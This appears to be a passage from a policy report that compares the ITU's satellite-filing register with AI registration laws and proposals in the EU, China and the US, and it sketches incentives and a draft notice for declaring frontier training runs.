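Deadlines remove entries for satellites that never enter service, but an entry can also outlast a satellite that once worked. No. 13.6 lets the Bureau question an entry if "reliable information" suggests that a state never brought the assignment into use, has stopped using it, or is using it in a way that differs from the notice. The Regulations do not define reliable information. A rival waiting for the same position has the strongest motive to supply it, and independent trackers can often check it because satellites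 are visible from the ground.

The Bureau must tell the administration why it is asking. If the administration agrees that the entry is wrong, the Bureau can correct or cancel it. An administration that does not reply within three months receives a reminder, and a second one a month later. If it still has not replied after another month, the Bureau can ask the Board to cancel the entry. An administration that ignores every letter keeps its entry for at least five months, plus the wait for the next Board meeting. Until the Board decides, the Bureau continues to take the assignment into account when it examines other administrations' notices.

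The Board used this procedure in July 2026 to remove the entry for BLMIT-1, the Chinese network, after two reminders went unanswered, and did not have to decide whether a satellite was there.

A government that answers the Bureau is much harder to deal with. If it insists that the satellite is operating and the Bureau disagrees, the Board has to investigate, and other administrations can send the Board evidence. The Board may be reluctant to contradict the government, as it was with Iran over Zohreh-2. Resolution 40 and public tracking have since made such claims easier to check, but neither the Bureau nor the Board can inspect a satellite.

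Few cancellation cases reach the Board. According to ITU, its agenda included requests to cancel STATSIONAR-M2 and CANYVAL-C under No. 13.6 in July 2025, and SOLIDARIDAD 2M and 2MA that November. Requests for KSU_CUBESAT in March 2026 and BLMIT-1 that July brought the total to six networks in four meetings. The Bureau can remove other entries without the Board when the administration agrees or a fixed deadline expires, so the small number of Board cases does not mean that the Master Register contains few stale entries.

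Article 14 lets an administration ask the Bureau to review a finding or any other decision. If the review does not settle the matter, the case goes to the Board, whose decision is final for both the Board and the Bureau. An administration that still disagrees can raise the matter at a world radiocommunication conference, which is a meeting of governments rather than a court and may be years away.

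### The 2027 conference

The next conference will consider some of the gaps in these rules. Resolution 8 covers only certain constellations. For the rest, nobody has settled how far a satellite can be from its filed orbit before the Bureau should challenge the entry under No. 13.6. The Board considered writing its own rule but dropped the idea in July 2026 after hearing from an ITU technical group. It told the Bureau to report to the conference and continue its existing practice until then.

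The Board's report on its difficulties with Resolution 22 will go to the same conference. The Board is also reviewing its Rules of Procedure to see which belong in the treaty. A September 2024 Space Intel Report headline suggested that the conference could show whether ITU was serious about restraining the growth of low-orbit constellations.

Several developing countries have asked for more time on grounds other than force majeure or a shared launch, but the Board has told them that it has no power to agree. A conference would first have to adopt criteria for such extensions. Until one does, a poor country that runs out of money in the sixth year faces the same deadline as a company that never meant to build anything. In July 2026, the Board noted with great regret that ITU's technical groups had not begun the study needed for these criteria, despite the Board's recommendation and earlier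 conference decisions.

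## AI registration rules and proposals so far

Several governments already require AI developers to declare some of their work. The names of these rules don't reliably show whether they amount to declaration, registration or licensing. The most important difference is whether a company has to wait for an answer before it goes ahead.

### The European Union's two systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has one reporting system for powerful models and another for sensitive uses of AI. The first covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that such a model belongs in a "systemic risk" class if its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve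 computing capacity long before a large training run ends, so a developer may have to notify the Commission while the model is still training.

The developer can argue in its notification that the model poses no such risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model that nobody has notified it about. It must publish a list of the models in the class, without revealing trade secrets. Their developers must test them for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

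The developer must declare the model to the Commission but does not need its approval to train or release it. The published list is a small register, but companies have no reason to rush onto it the way governments rush to file for satellites, because an entry brings a company only extra duties.

The second system is a database of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Before putting one on the market, the company enters its name and contact details, the system's purpose, a short description of how it works, and the countries where it will be available. If the Act lists a system's use as high-risk but the company decides that the system is not, the company must still register it. Public authorities may not use a system of a listed type if they find that it is missing from the database.

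The EU's database of high-risk AI systems is a true register, but it records uses rather than models. It would list a hiring tool built on a frontier model, but not the model itself. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, and in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most of the listed uses.

### China's filings

Since March 2022, China has required companies to file the algorithms behind online services that recommend or rank content and could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the company must give the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the algorithm's type and purpose and the company's own risk assessment. The regulator then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the company must display. Because companies file after launch, this is registration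 rather than prior approval.

Generative AI services face a stricter procedure if they are open to the Chinese public and could influence opinion. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment as well as an algorithm filing. The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Provincial officials review the results and can run their own tests before the national regulator accepts the filing.

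Chinese law calls both procedures *bei'an*, which means putting something on file. But a company must complete the generative AI filing before it can offer a chatbot to the public, and the regulator can delay it, so in practice this is licensing. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing. Another 105 applications had gone through a lighter procedure that year because they relied on a model already on file.

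The generative AI rules do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore carry out the largest training run in the country without filing anything under them until it released the model to the public there.

### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, came closest to a declaration of training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies had to report to the federal government any training run above 10^26 operations that they were carrying out or planning. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and safety test results. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to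 report their location and capacity.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this into a regular quarterly report that would cover training planned for the following six months. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this alone because the duty rested on a previous president's executive order. A government that wanted to withdraw the Radio Regulations would need the other member states to agree.

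California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish their general approach to catastrophic risk and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on the model's intended uses and risk assessments. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which can include models that no outsider can use. They normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office.

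New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows California's law closely, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It sets up an office within the state's financial regulator, where large developers must file a statement identifying themselves and their main owners. New York will therefore have a register of companies, but neither state will have a register of models or require developers to wait for approval before a release.

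In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. That same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not allow them back until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

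Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice. One forced withdrawal and one limited release are not much evidence of a settled system, but a company that has seen the government force a rival's product off the market has good reason to ask officials before releasing its own, regardless of the order's terms. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or how officials decide.

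| Rule | Who can see the information | Consequence of not complying | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification of models above 10^25 operations | The Commission. The public sees a list of models. | A fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Declaration, with a public list |
| EU high-risk database | Mostly public. Police, migration and border entries are not. | A fine, normally with the same upper limit | Registration |
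| Chinese algorithm filing | The regulator. The public sees a summary. | A warning, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Registration |
| Chinese generative AI filing | The regulator. The public sees a list of services. | The company cannot lawfully open the service to the public. | Licensing in practice |
| US reporting rule, 2023 to 2025 | The federal government | A fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | Declaration, now repealed |
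| California's frontier law | The public sees the published reports. State officials see risk summaries and incident reports. | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Declaration |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | A penalty of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Declaration, with a register of companies |
| US access framework, 2026 | The federal government | Participation is voluntary, but the government has forced a withdrawal by other means. | Voluntary access, close to licensing in practice |

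None of these rules requires a government to share what it learns with other governments. The Bureau circulates each radio filing to every administration, whereas an AI report filed in California or China stays with the government that received it unless officials choose to share it. The public lists are the main exception, but they contain little that a foreign government couldn't learn from the developers' own announcements.

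### Two designs for a national register

The EU's draft AI law, as it stood in July 2023, would have required developers to enter foundation models, the kind that underlie ChatGPT, in a public database. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a confidential registry instead. It would cover models with capabilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Developers would describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to their own government, but would not hand over the model or the data.

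The penalties would apply to customers as well as developers, because both deploying and using an unregistered model would be unlawful. A bank buying an AI service would therefore ask the developer for proof of registration, which would reduce the government's enforcement work. A developer that made inadequate or deceptive disclosures could lose its registration and therefore its right to sell.

Such a system is still registration if the office has to accept every complete and truthful form. But if officials can call a disclosure "inadequate" because they are worried about what the model can do, they are deciding which models may be sold, and the register has become a licensing system. Hadfield and colleagues say that registration need not bring other requirements with it, but they also describe it as a foundation for licensing in areas such as the power grid. The Bureau has less room to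 turn registration into licensing, because the treaty specifies what it examines and lets a government insist on an entry after an unfavourable finding.

They also argue that registration would separate scrupulous developers from the rest. Most developers who complied would mean no harm, and anyone who evaded such a light duty would deserve a closer look. But evaders would not appear in the register, so the government would have to learn of an unregistered model from a customer, a rival or an informer. A developer with no outside customers might escape notice altogether.

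Hadfield and colleagues say some of this could begin without new legislation, because existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might be enough. The events of June 2026 partly support this view, since export-control law was strong enough to remove a model from the market, a much greater power than a modest register needs.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turn the idea into a full design. Hadfield is one of the authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the work, so it is a development of the 2023 proposal rather than independent support for it. Developers would register each qualifying model before deployment. An entry would include:

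- the developer's identity and whether the model is open-source
- the number of parameters, the training compute and the hardware
- the amount, type and origin of the training data
- a general description of the model's architecture and functions
- the security protecting the model
- the results of any tests, and how the developer monitors the model after release.

The list is long for a register that is meant to be "minimal", but a careful developer would already have most of the information. McKernon and colleagues would also reduce the work by letting developers group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable ones. The threshold would be set above every model already deployed in September 2024, so none of those would have to be registered. The proposal does not include licensing or a mandatory safety standard.

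Developers would also have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The Master Register has no routine check of this kind. Confirming an entry would take little effort, and officials would quickly see from missed confirmations which entries were out of date.

Governments would keep the register "pragmatically confidential" and run it mostly themselves. Customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, as in the 2023 proposal. A developer that failed to comply would be fined a percentage of its annual turnover. A percentage matters because a fixed fine large enough to worry a company with billions in revenue could bankrupt a small one.

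Much of the argument for this design relies on comparisons with other industries. American law requires companies to register food facilities, medical devices and products containing nuclear material, and the EU requires chemical suppliers to register any substance they manufacture or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Registering a corporation gives the courts a named agent who can receive legal papers on its behalf. The corporate comparison supports a simple register well, because a government cannot hold a developer responsible without identifying it.

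The comparisons with dangerous products are less helpful. McKernon and colleagues report that American officials inspect laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and check the backgrounds of key staff. The nuclear regulator inspects manufacturers regularly, and the registers for drugs and devices support approval before sale. These registers work alongside inspectors and licences, so their record is weak evidence of how a register would perform without either.

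The design is national, but entries would follow international standards so that governments could compare them. McKernon and colleagues expect this to help governments exchange information faster in an emergency. A shared format would help, but governments would still have to agree in advance on what to disclose to one another, and confidential registers make that harder.

### International bodies and a register of chips

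Belfield (2025) goes further, proposing four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI. National regulators would collect risk assessments and reports on how data centres use their computing power, and could require approval before a large training run or a release. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor these national systems and certify those that met its standard. Companies would deal with their own national regulator, much as satellite operators deal with their own national administration.

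A Secure Chips Agreement would penalize states by barring any country without a certified system from importing advanced AI chips. The ITU has no comparable penalty, since a state that ignores the Board can still buy transmitters. But the ban would work only while a few allied countries controlled the supply of chips, and it would not affect a country that could make its own. The plan also depends on national licensing, so it would require much more of governments than a register would.

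A register of chips would need less cooperation from developers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) suggests an international registry in which each advanced chip has a unique identifier. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, so the registry would show how many chips each owner had. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a similar directory of chip owners as part of a system for verifying training runs, because inspectors cannot check a data centre they do not know about.

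Chips are much easier to count than models because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Inspectors would have a reason to investigate if a registered owner could not show them a chip, whatever the legal penalty. Governments would probably have to keep the chips' locations confidential, because a public list would help thieves and saboteurs. The main limit of a chip register is that it does not record how the chips are used. The Master Register, by contrast, records how a station will use a frequency but not who owns the transmitter.

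### The ITU's own position on AI

None of these proposals uses the Master Register as its model, and there is no sign that any government or researcher has formally proposed doing so. The comparison is this report's own, based on the radio rules and the AI laws and proposals, so there is no tested draft or published criticism of it to draw on.

The closest proposal within the ITU was HILL's *Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), submitted to an expert group on another ITU treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations. It supported binding treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. Such provisions would limit AI within one industry, not record models or training runs.

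The ITU's existing mandate on AI is Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022). States adopted it at the plenipotentiary conference in Bucharest, drawing on texts from European countries and from the United States and Canada. The resolution concerns AI in connection with telecommunications and gives the ITU no power to register or inspect models. In the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General grouped the organisation's AI work under three headings: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy.

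Resolution 214 came up for revision at the Doha conference in November 2026. The United States, which had helped write the resolution, now wanted to narrow it. *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a commentary by Anthony Rutkowski published on CircleID a week before the conference, reports that the American text would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", deleted references to shared concerns, and barred the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics. That ban would have covered an AI register run by the ITU. The other five proposals came from African, Arab and European groups, from Australia, and jointly from China, India and Viet Nam. Rutkowski describes them as modest.

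The EU did not want a large role for the ITU either. The Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026) supports ITU work on the benefits of AI for sustainable development, "within its mandate" and together with other UN agencies. It opposes any substantive revision of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a position that would close off the route HILL's submission relied on.

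The conference ended on 27 November. Representatives of 179 states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The announced AI priorities were setting standards for security and interoperability and building technical expertise in developing countries. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that states reached consensus on their priorities, including those for AI. The announced outcome includes no AI register and no request for the ITU to study one. The ITU restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so the public could not immediately see how much of the American text remained.

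Standards may still help a future register by setting out how to describe a model or count its training compute, so that different governments' records are comparable. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argues that standards bodies do the actual governing when treaties are not achievable, and that China has understood this better than other countries. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs the ITU's study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is. However, ITU standards are voluntary unless national law adopts them, so a standard alone would not oblige anyone to submit a record.

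The United States took a different view of the register the ITU already has. Its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) included, alongside the amendments on AI, a draft resolution calling for transparency, predictability and efficiency in the processing of satellite filings. American companies need the Bureau to process their filings on time, but have no comparable need for an international office to record their models.

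## Why anyone would register: the incentive in radio and in AI

An AI register modelled on the Master Register would work only if governments wanted a place in it. The argument that they would want one runs as follows:

1. The activity can harm people in other countries.
2. A government that registers gains from being on record.
3. Governments will therefore declare what they are doing even if nobody forces them to.

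Governments register their radio stations because other governments then have to take them into account. With satellites, the problem has been too many filings. Like radio interference, AI can harm people across borders, but the harm works differently, and by default a developer gains nothing from registering a system.

### Harm without interference

Radio stations on the same frequency can ruin each other's signals, but a training run in one country does not slow or corrupt a training run in another. The developers may compete for chips or electricity, but a register of training runs would not give them more of either.

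The AI harms that worry governments fall mostly on people who don't develop AI. McKernon and colleagues list cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, disinformation and economic disruption. If criminals use a Ruritanian model to shut down a hospital in Graustark, the developer's next training run still goes ahead as planned. In this respect AI is less like radio than like a factory that pollutes a river. The people downstream want the factory registered, but its owner gains nothing by registering it.

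Some harms could reach the developer's own country. A model that nobody could control, for example, would endanger everyone, including the people who built it. That is a good reason for a government to track its own companies, which it can do with a national register. It is a weaker reason to share that information with foreign governments, unless they do the same.

Registration also reveals more in AI than in radio. Once a station is on the air, anyone with a suitable receiver can measure its frequency and estimate its power. Outsiders cannot easily learn how much compute a training run will use, when it will start or what data it will draw on. Competitors could use a declaration to judge how far a company has got, spies could use it to choose which data centre to target, and regulators could respond to it with awkward questions.

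### When declaring is worth it

A simple model sets these considerations against one another. A developer or government declares a run when

B + q × F > D

where B is the benefit of an entry, q is the probability that others would discover a concealed run, F is the penalty for concealing it, and D is the cost of disclosure. In radio, B is usually large and D small, so governments file even if nobody would punish them for staying silent.

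Suppose a concealed AI run has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and the penalty is $100 million. The expected penalty is then $10 million. The table compares three invented runs, first with no benefit from registering and then with a benefit of $15 million.

| Run | Cost of disclosure | No benefit (B + q × F = $10 million) | Benefit of $15 million (B + q × F = $25 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
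| Routine commercial run | $2 million | Declared | Declared |
| Frontier commercial run | $20 million | Concealed | Declared |
| Secret military run | $500 million | Concealed | Concealed |

If registering brings no benefit, the register contains only the run that nobody was concerned about. For penalties alone to bring in the frontier run, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million at a 10 per cent chance of discovery, or the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20 per cent with the penalty unchanged. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too low even if discovery were certain. The military run would require a penalty of more than $5 billion at the same 10 per cent chance of discovery.

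Those penalties are meant for a government to impose on a company. If filing were limited to governments, as it is in radio, the offender would be a state, and an international office would have no obvious way to collect $100 million from it. F would then be whatever other governments chose to do in response, which might be very little.

The model leaves out law, habit and reputation, which lead governments to follow many treaties that offer them little in return. Two existing registers show how much these influences can achieve.

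### The UN register of space objects

The Registration Convention, in force since 1976, requires its parties to record the objects they launch into space and send the details to the United Nations, which keeps them in a register separate from the Master Register. The UN register shows which state is responsible for which object, but an entry does not reserve an orbit or give protection from interference.

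States mostly comply with satellite registration. *Registration of Objects Launched into Outer Space* (2023), a study by the UN's space office, UNOOSA, reports that states had registered 15,550 of the almost 17,000 satellites launched since the space age began.

Registration may be falling behind launches. A UNOOSA post reproduced by Gondola gives a record 2,636 registrations in 2025, while the European Space Agency's *Space Environment Report* (2026) counts 4,409 payloads added to orbit that year. The two figures don't give a compliance rate, because some registrations were for earlier launches and the two organisations may count differently. Still, the number of unregistered satellites probably grew by more than a thousand. However, the agency also finds that the delay between launch and registration is shrinking and that states are now registering some old objects.

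States comply largely because they lose little by registering. They normally register a satellite after launch, when others can already track it, so the entry reveals little. UNOOSA's public index also includes unregistered satellites, which makes omissions easy to spot. In the model's terms, D is close to zero and q is close to one. Some states register satellites without a treaty obligation. Among the study's participants that had registered anything, 13 per cent had made their latest submission under a voluntary UN resolution.

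National licensing helps too. Some governments require satellite operators to hand over the details after launch, with deadlines ranging from 14 days to three months. One government enters each satellite in its national registry when it authorises the launch, and can then notify the UN about two weeks after receiving the final orbital data.

Many of the gaps come from confusion. Governments told UNOOSA they had expected another state to register a satellite, or that the operator had not yet sent the information. Others thought they did not have to register student satellites or ones that had already fallen to Earth.

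UNOOSA found that some states regard military and intelligence satellites as "deniable" and see no need to register them, although the Convention makes no exception for them. Other states register them under descriptions such as "Satellite conducting missions assigned by the Government", which meet the formal requirement but reveal little. The Convention also requires states to report when a satellite leaves orbit, but fewer than a third of the parties in the study said they did or would. Some of the rest had not yet had a satellite come down.

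### Chemical weapons declarations

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare certain chemicals and industrial plants every year, although declaring them leads to inspections and gives no protection. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a model United Nations conference, explains that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reviews the declarations and regularly inspects declared sites to check them. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection.

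Many declarations arrive on time. OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 83 states that had declared activities for 2024 by the end of May 2025. Of these, 69 (83 per cent) had met the March deadline. Later declarations brought the total to 90 by March 2026, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). That lowers the on-time share to 77 per cent. For 2025, 66 states met the deadline.

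These percentages leave out any state that had something to declare but never did. In 2025 the OPCW asked eight states that had declared activities for 2023 but sent nothing for 2024 whether those activities still needed declaring. An AI register would need similar follow-up, since a missing declaration could mean that a developer had stopped training large models or had only stopped reporting them.

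A declaration can also be false. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared a chemical weapons programme. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. But inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions in the declaration. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) concludes that it still cannot be considered accurate and complete. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the programme.

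In 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the discrepancies. Syria did neither, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights under the Convention. The government still did not comply, and inspectors began visiting the additional locations only in March 2025, after new authorities had taken power and agreed to cooperate.

In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

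Inspectors in Syria confirmed that the government had destroyed what it had declared, and they found enough contradictions for the OPCW to distrust the rest of the declaration. They could not make this hostile government reveal its hidden weapons, because the government had far more to lose by admitting to them than from the penalty for hiding them.

The space and chemical registers suggest that states will register some things even when they get no benefit from it. If a treaty required AI registration and the form was short, governments would probably declare many ordinary training runs. But some states leave out their military satellites, and Syria left out chemical weapons, so the most sensitive AI runs would probably be missing too. An unregistered run would also be harder to notice than an unregistered satellite, which telescopes can track.

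### Benefits that could be attached to an entry

The best reply is that governments could make an AI entry valuable. Recognition of a radio station has value only because states agreed to give it legal effect, and they could agree to do something similar for AI. An entry could bring at least four benefits: access to markets, access to chips, mutual recognition of safety tests, and reassurance of rivals.

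Market access is the easiest incentive to arrange, because any government with a large market can grant it alone. McKernon and colleagues would require customers to use only registered models, and would rely on this more than on fines. China's generative AI filings already work much the same way.

The threat of losing a market works only on companies that want to sell there. An American developer with no plans to offer its model in China would lose nothing if China shut it out, and a Chinese developer that sells only at home would lose nothing if the United States did the same. The threat also has no effect on a government or company that keeps its model for internal use. Tying market access to registration would therefore get some American and Chinese commercial models registered, but few of the training runs that each country most wants to know about.

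Access to chips would be an incentive even for developers who don't sell their models, because they need chips to train them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that a government let only developers that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. A few governments could control the supply because, Belfield notes, many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export rules has six to 59 manufacturers. The plan assumes that progress will keep requiring more and more compute. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread across many sites changed that.

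A government could impose this condition on its own companies without a treaty, but the condition is weak as an international reward. The United States already has the chips, so the condition gives it no reason to declare its own runs. To reward China for declaring, the United States would have to sell a rival the chips that its export controls are meant to withhold. China would then depend on a supply that the United States could cut off. Chinese officials would have good reason to expect that it might, because the United States used export controls against one of its own companies, Anthropic, in June 2026. They would probably prefer to invest in Chinese chips.

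If regulators recognized one another's safety tests, a developer that had registered a model and tested it in Seoul would not have to repeat the tests in Paris. This would save companies time and money wherever several countries required similar tests. It would work best among governments whose testers already cooperate. Belfield lists the members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which in 2024 included the United States, Japan, South Korea and several European countries but not China.

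Extending the arrangement to China would be difficult. The Chinese assessment checks whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable to the authorities, while European law requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so passing one is little indication of whether a model would pass the other. The two governments could agree on a shared test for a narrow danger, such as help with making biological weapons, but each would still have to trust the other's laboratories or send its own staff to observe.

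Reassurance is the one benefit that the United States and China could give each other directly. If each fears that the other is secretly racing ahead, both may train faster and test less than they would like. A believable declaration could reduce that fear, and the declaring country would benefit if its rival slowed down. But an honest declaration of an enormous training run might alarm a rival that had assumed it was ahead.

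The difficulty is making the declaration believable. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is hiding a large run. If Beijing would say that it had declared everything whether or not this was true, its statement should leave the estimate at 30 per cent. Now suppose inspectors would find a hidden run 60 per cent of the time, and they find nothing. The estimate should then fall to about 15 per cent:

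(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

Inspection provides most of the reassurance, and the register mainly gives inspectors a statement to check. If both countries accepted inspections, reassurance would be the most durable of the four benefits between them, because neither would depend on the other for customers or chips. Each could also withdraw its reassurance as soon as the other stopped cooperating. Among allies, market access and recognition of tests would be easier to set up and would probably attract more entries.

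### Rationing compute by order of filing

A benefit can also attract the wrong declarations. Suppose states agree to limit frontier training worldwide to 10^28 operations a year and divide this into ten places of 10^27 operations each. They give the places to whoever files first, and holders can sell them. Five developers each plan to use two places, so there are exactly enough.

A place is worth $200 million to a developer that needs it, while a filing for an imaginary run costs only $1 million because it discloses no secrets. A speculative filing is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of winning a place that the filer can sell, which is the same calculation that makes paper satellites profitable. So each developer files for all ten places, and the register now lists 50 runs, although the five developers plan only ten between them.

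The developer that files fastest gets all ten places, uses two, and can sell the other eight or keep them from its rivals. The other four developers must buy places, wait a year or train in secret. Declaring their runs no longer helps them, so the rationing that led developers to file for 40 imaginary runs also gives these four a reason to hide the runs they carry out.

States could reduce the speculation by making places expire within months and banning their sale. They could also give each country a fixed share in advance, as they did in some satellite bands. But the United States and China would then have to agree on their shares, and each would want enough to stay ahead of the other.

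Market access, recognition of tests and reassurance do not make developers race to file first, because one developer's registration does not reduce the benefits available to the next. Access to chips could create a race if demand exceeded supply and sellers served registered developers in order of filing. An AI register could avoid the problem by recording the filing date without giving it any legal effect.

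## Declaring frontier training runs

If filing early brings no legal advantage, a notice about a training run only has to tell other governments that a large run is coming and give inspectors figures to check. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, lists what a developer would submit before training: details of the model, a timeline, estimates of how its capabilities will develop, and safety and security measures that officials can verify. A declaration could include much the same information without making the developer wait for permission.

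### A draft notice

Zenda Models, an invented company, plans to train a model called ZM-4 in Ruritania. It has 75,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second on this kind of work. Together they would complete 3 × 10^26 operations in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Ruritania's government files this notice on 1 March 2028.

| Field | Entry for ZM-4 | Nearest equivalent for a satellite network |
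|---|---|---|
| Filing state | Ruritania | The filing administration |
| Developer | Zenda Models and its main owners | The operator, which filers disclose under Resolution 49 |
| Site | One data centre, with a maximum electrical load of 120 megawatts | Orbital position and earth stations |
| Chips | 75,000, with their type and owner | Manufacturer and number of satellites ordered |
| Planned compute | 2 × 10^26 operations for pretraining and 10^26 for reinforcement learning, all in 16-bit arithmetic | Frequencies and transmitted power |
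| Dates | 1 May to 25 August 2028 | Date of bringing into use |
| Earlier models | ZM-3 will write part of the training data. | None |
| Safety measures | Capability tests after every 3 × 10^25 operations, a named manager who can halt the run, and protection of the weights against theft | None. Limits on transmitted power come closest. |

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, the second stage, the model attempts tasks and a computer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

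The state, developer and date fields carry over from radio with little change. The chip field is useful because an examiner can estimate the site's capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If Zenda declared the same chips and dates but only 5 × 10^25 operations, five-sixths of that capacity would be unexplained. Zenda might be using the rest to serve customers, and the examiner could ask whether it was.

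The safety field has no good counterpart. The Bureau can calculate probable interference from a satellite's power and position, but nobody can use a list of planned tests to calculate how dangerous a model will be. An examiner could only check that the developer had named its tests and, later, that it had run them. Security is a little easier to compare. Belfield describes a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, on which a company at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. No AI company met that level in 2024. In its notice, a developer could give a level on this scale instead of a paragraph of assurances.

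A small staff could handle these notices. Belfield expected international oversight to focus on five to ten companies, each doing one or two frontier runs a year, which would mean at most 20 notices a year. The number would be much higher if states set a low threshold or counted every later round of training as a new run.

### Timing, updates and lapse

Ruritania submits its notice two months before the run. A reasonable rule might require notice between 30 days and six months ahead. The six-month limit would discourage companies from declaring runs they had barely planned. The 30-day minimum matters because a run can pass a threshold quickly. At Zenda's speed, ZM-4 would reach the EU's 10^25 operations in less than four days, so a government that heard about the run two weeks later would find the threshold already passed.

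Some other rules from radio registration would also suit training runs, with shorter time limits. If Zenda hadn't started by 30 July, 90 days after the planned date, the declaration would lapse and Ruritania would have to file again. Zenda would have two weeks to report a change of site or an increase of more than 25 per cent in planned compute. Developers do change their plans, stopping a run early if it goes badly or extending it if it goes well.

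Entries for satellite constellations in the Master Register are cut back at milestones over seven years, but a four-month training run needs only one correction. Within 30 days of finishing, Zenda would report the compute it had used, and the office would replace the planned figure. If Zenda regularly declared 3 × 10^26 operations and used 10^26, other governments would start to discount its notices.

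### Compute as a proxy

A radio frequency is an exact quantity, and sharing one causes interference. Training compute is also a number, but governments care about it only as an indicator of what the model will be able to do. They use it because a developer can state it in advance. Belfield notes that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training or even releasing it.

Compute is becoming a poorer guide to which training runs are at the frontier. Kaplan (2026) reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, so this is a developer's account of its own models. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic clarified that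 the figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less.

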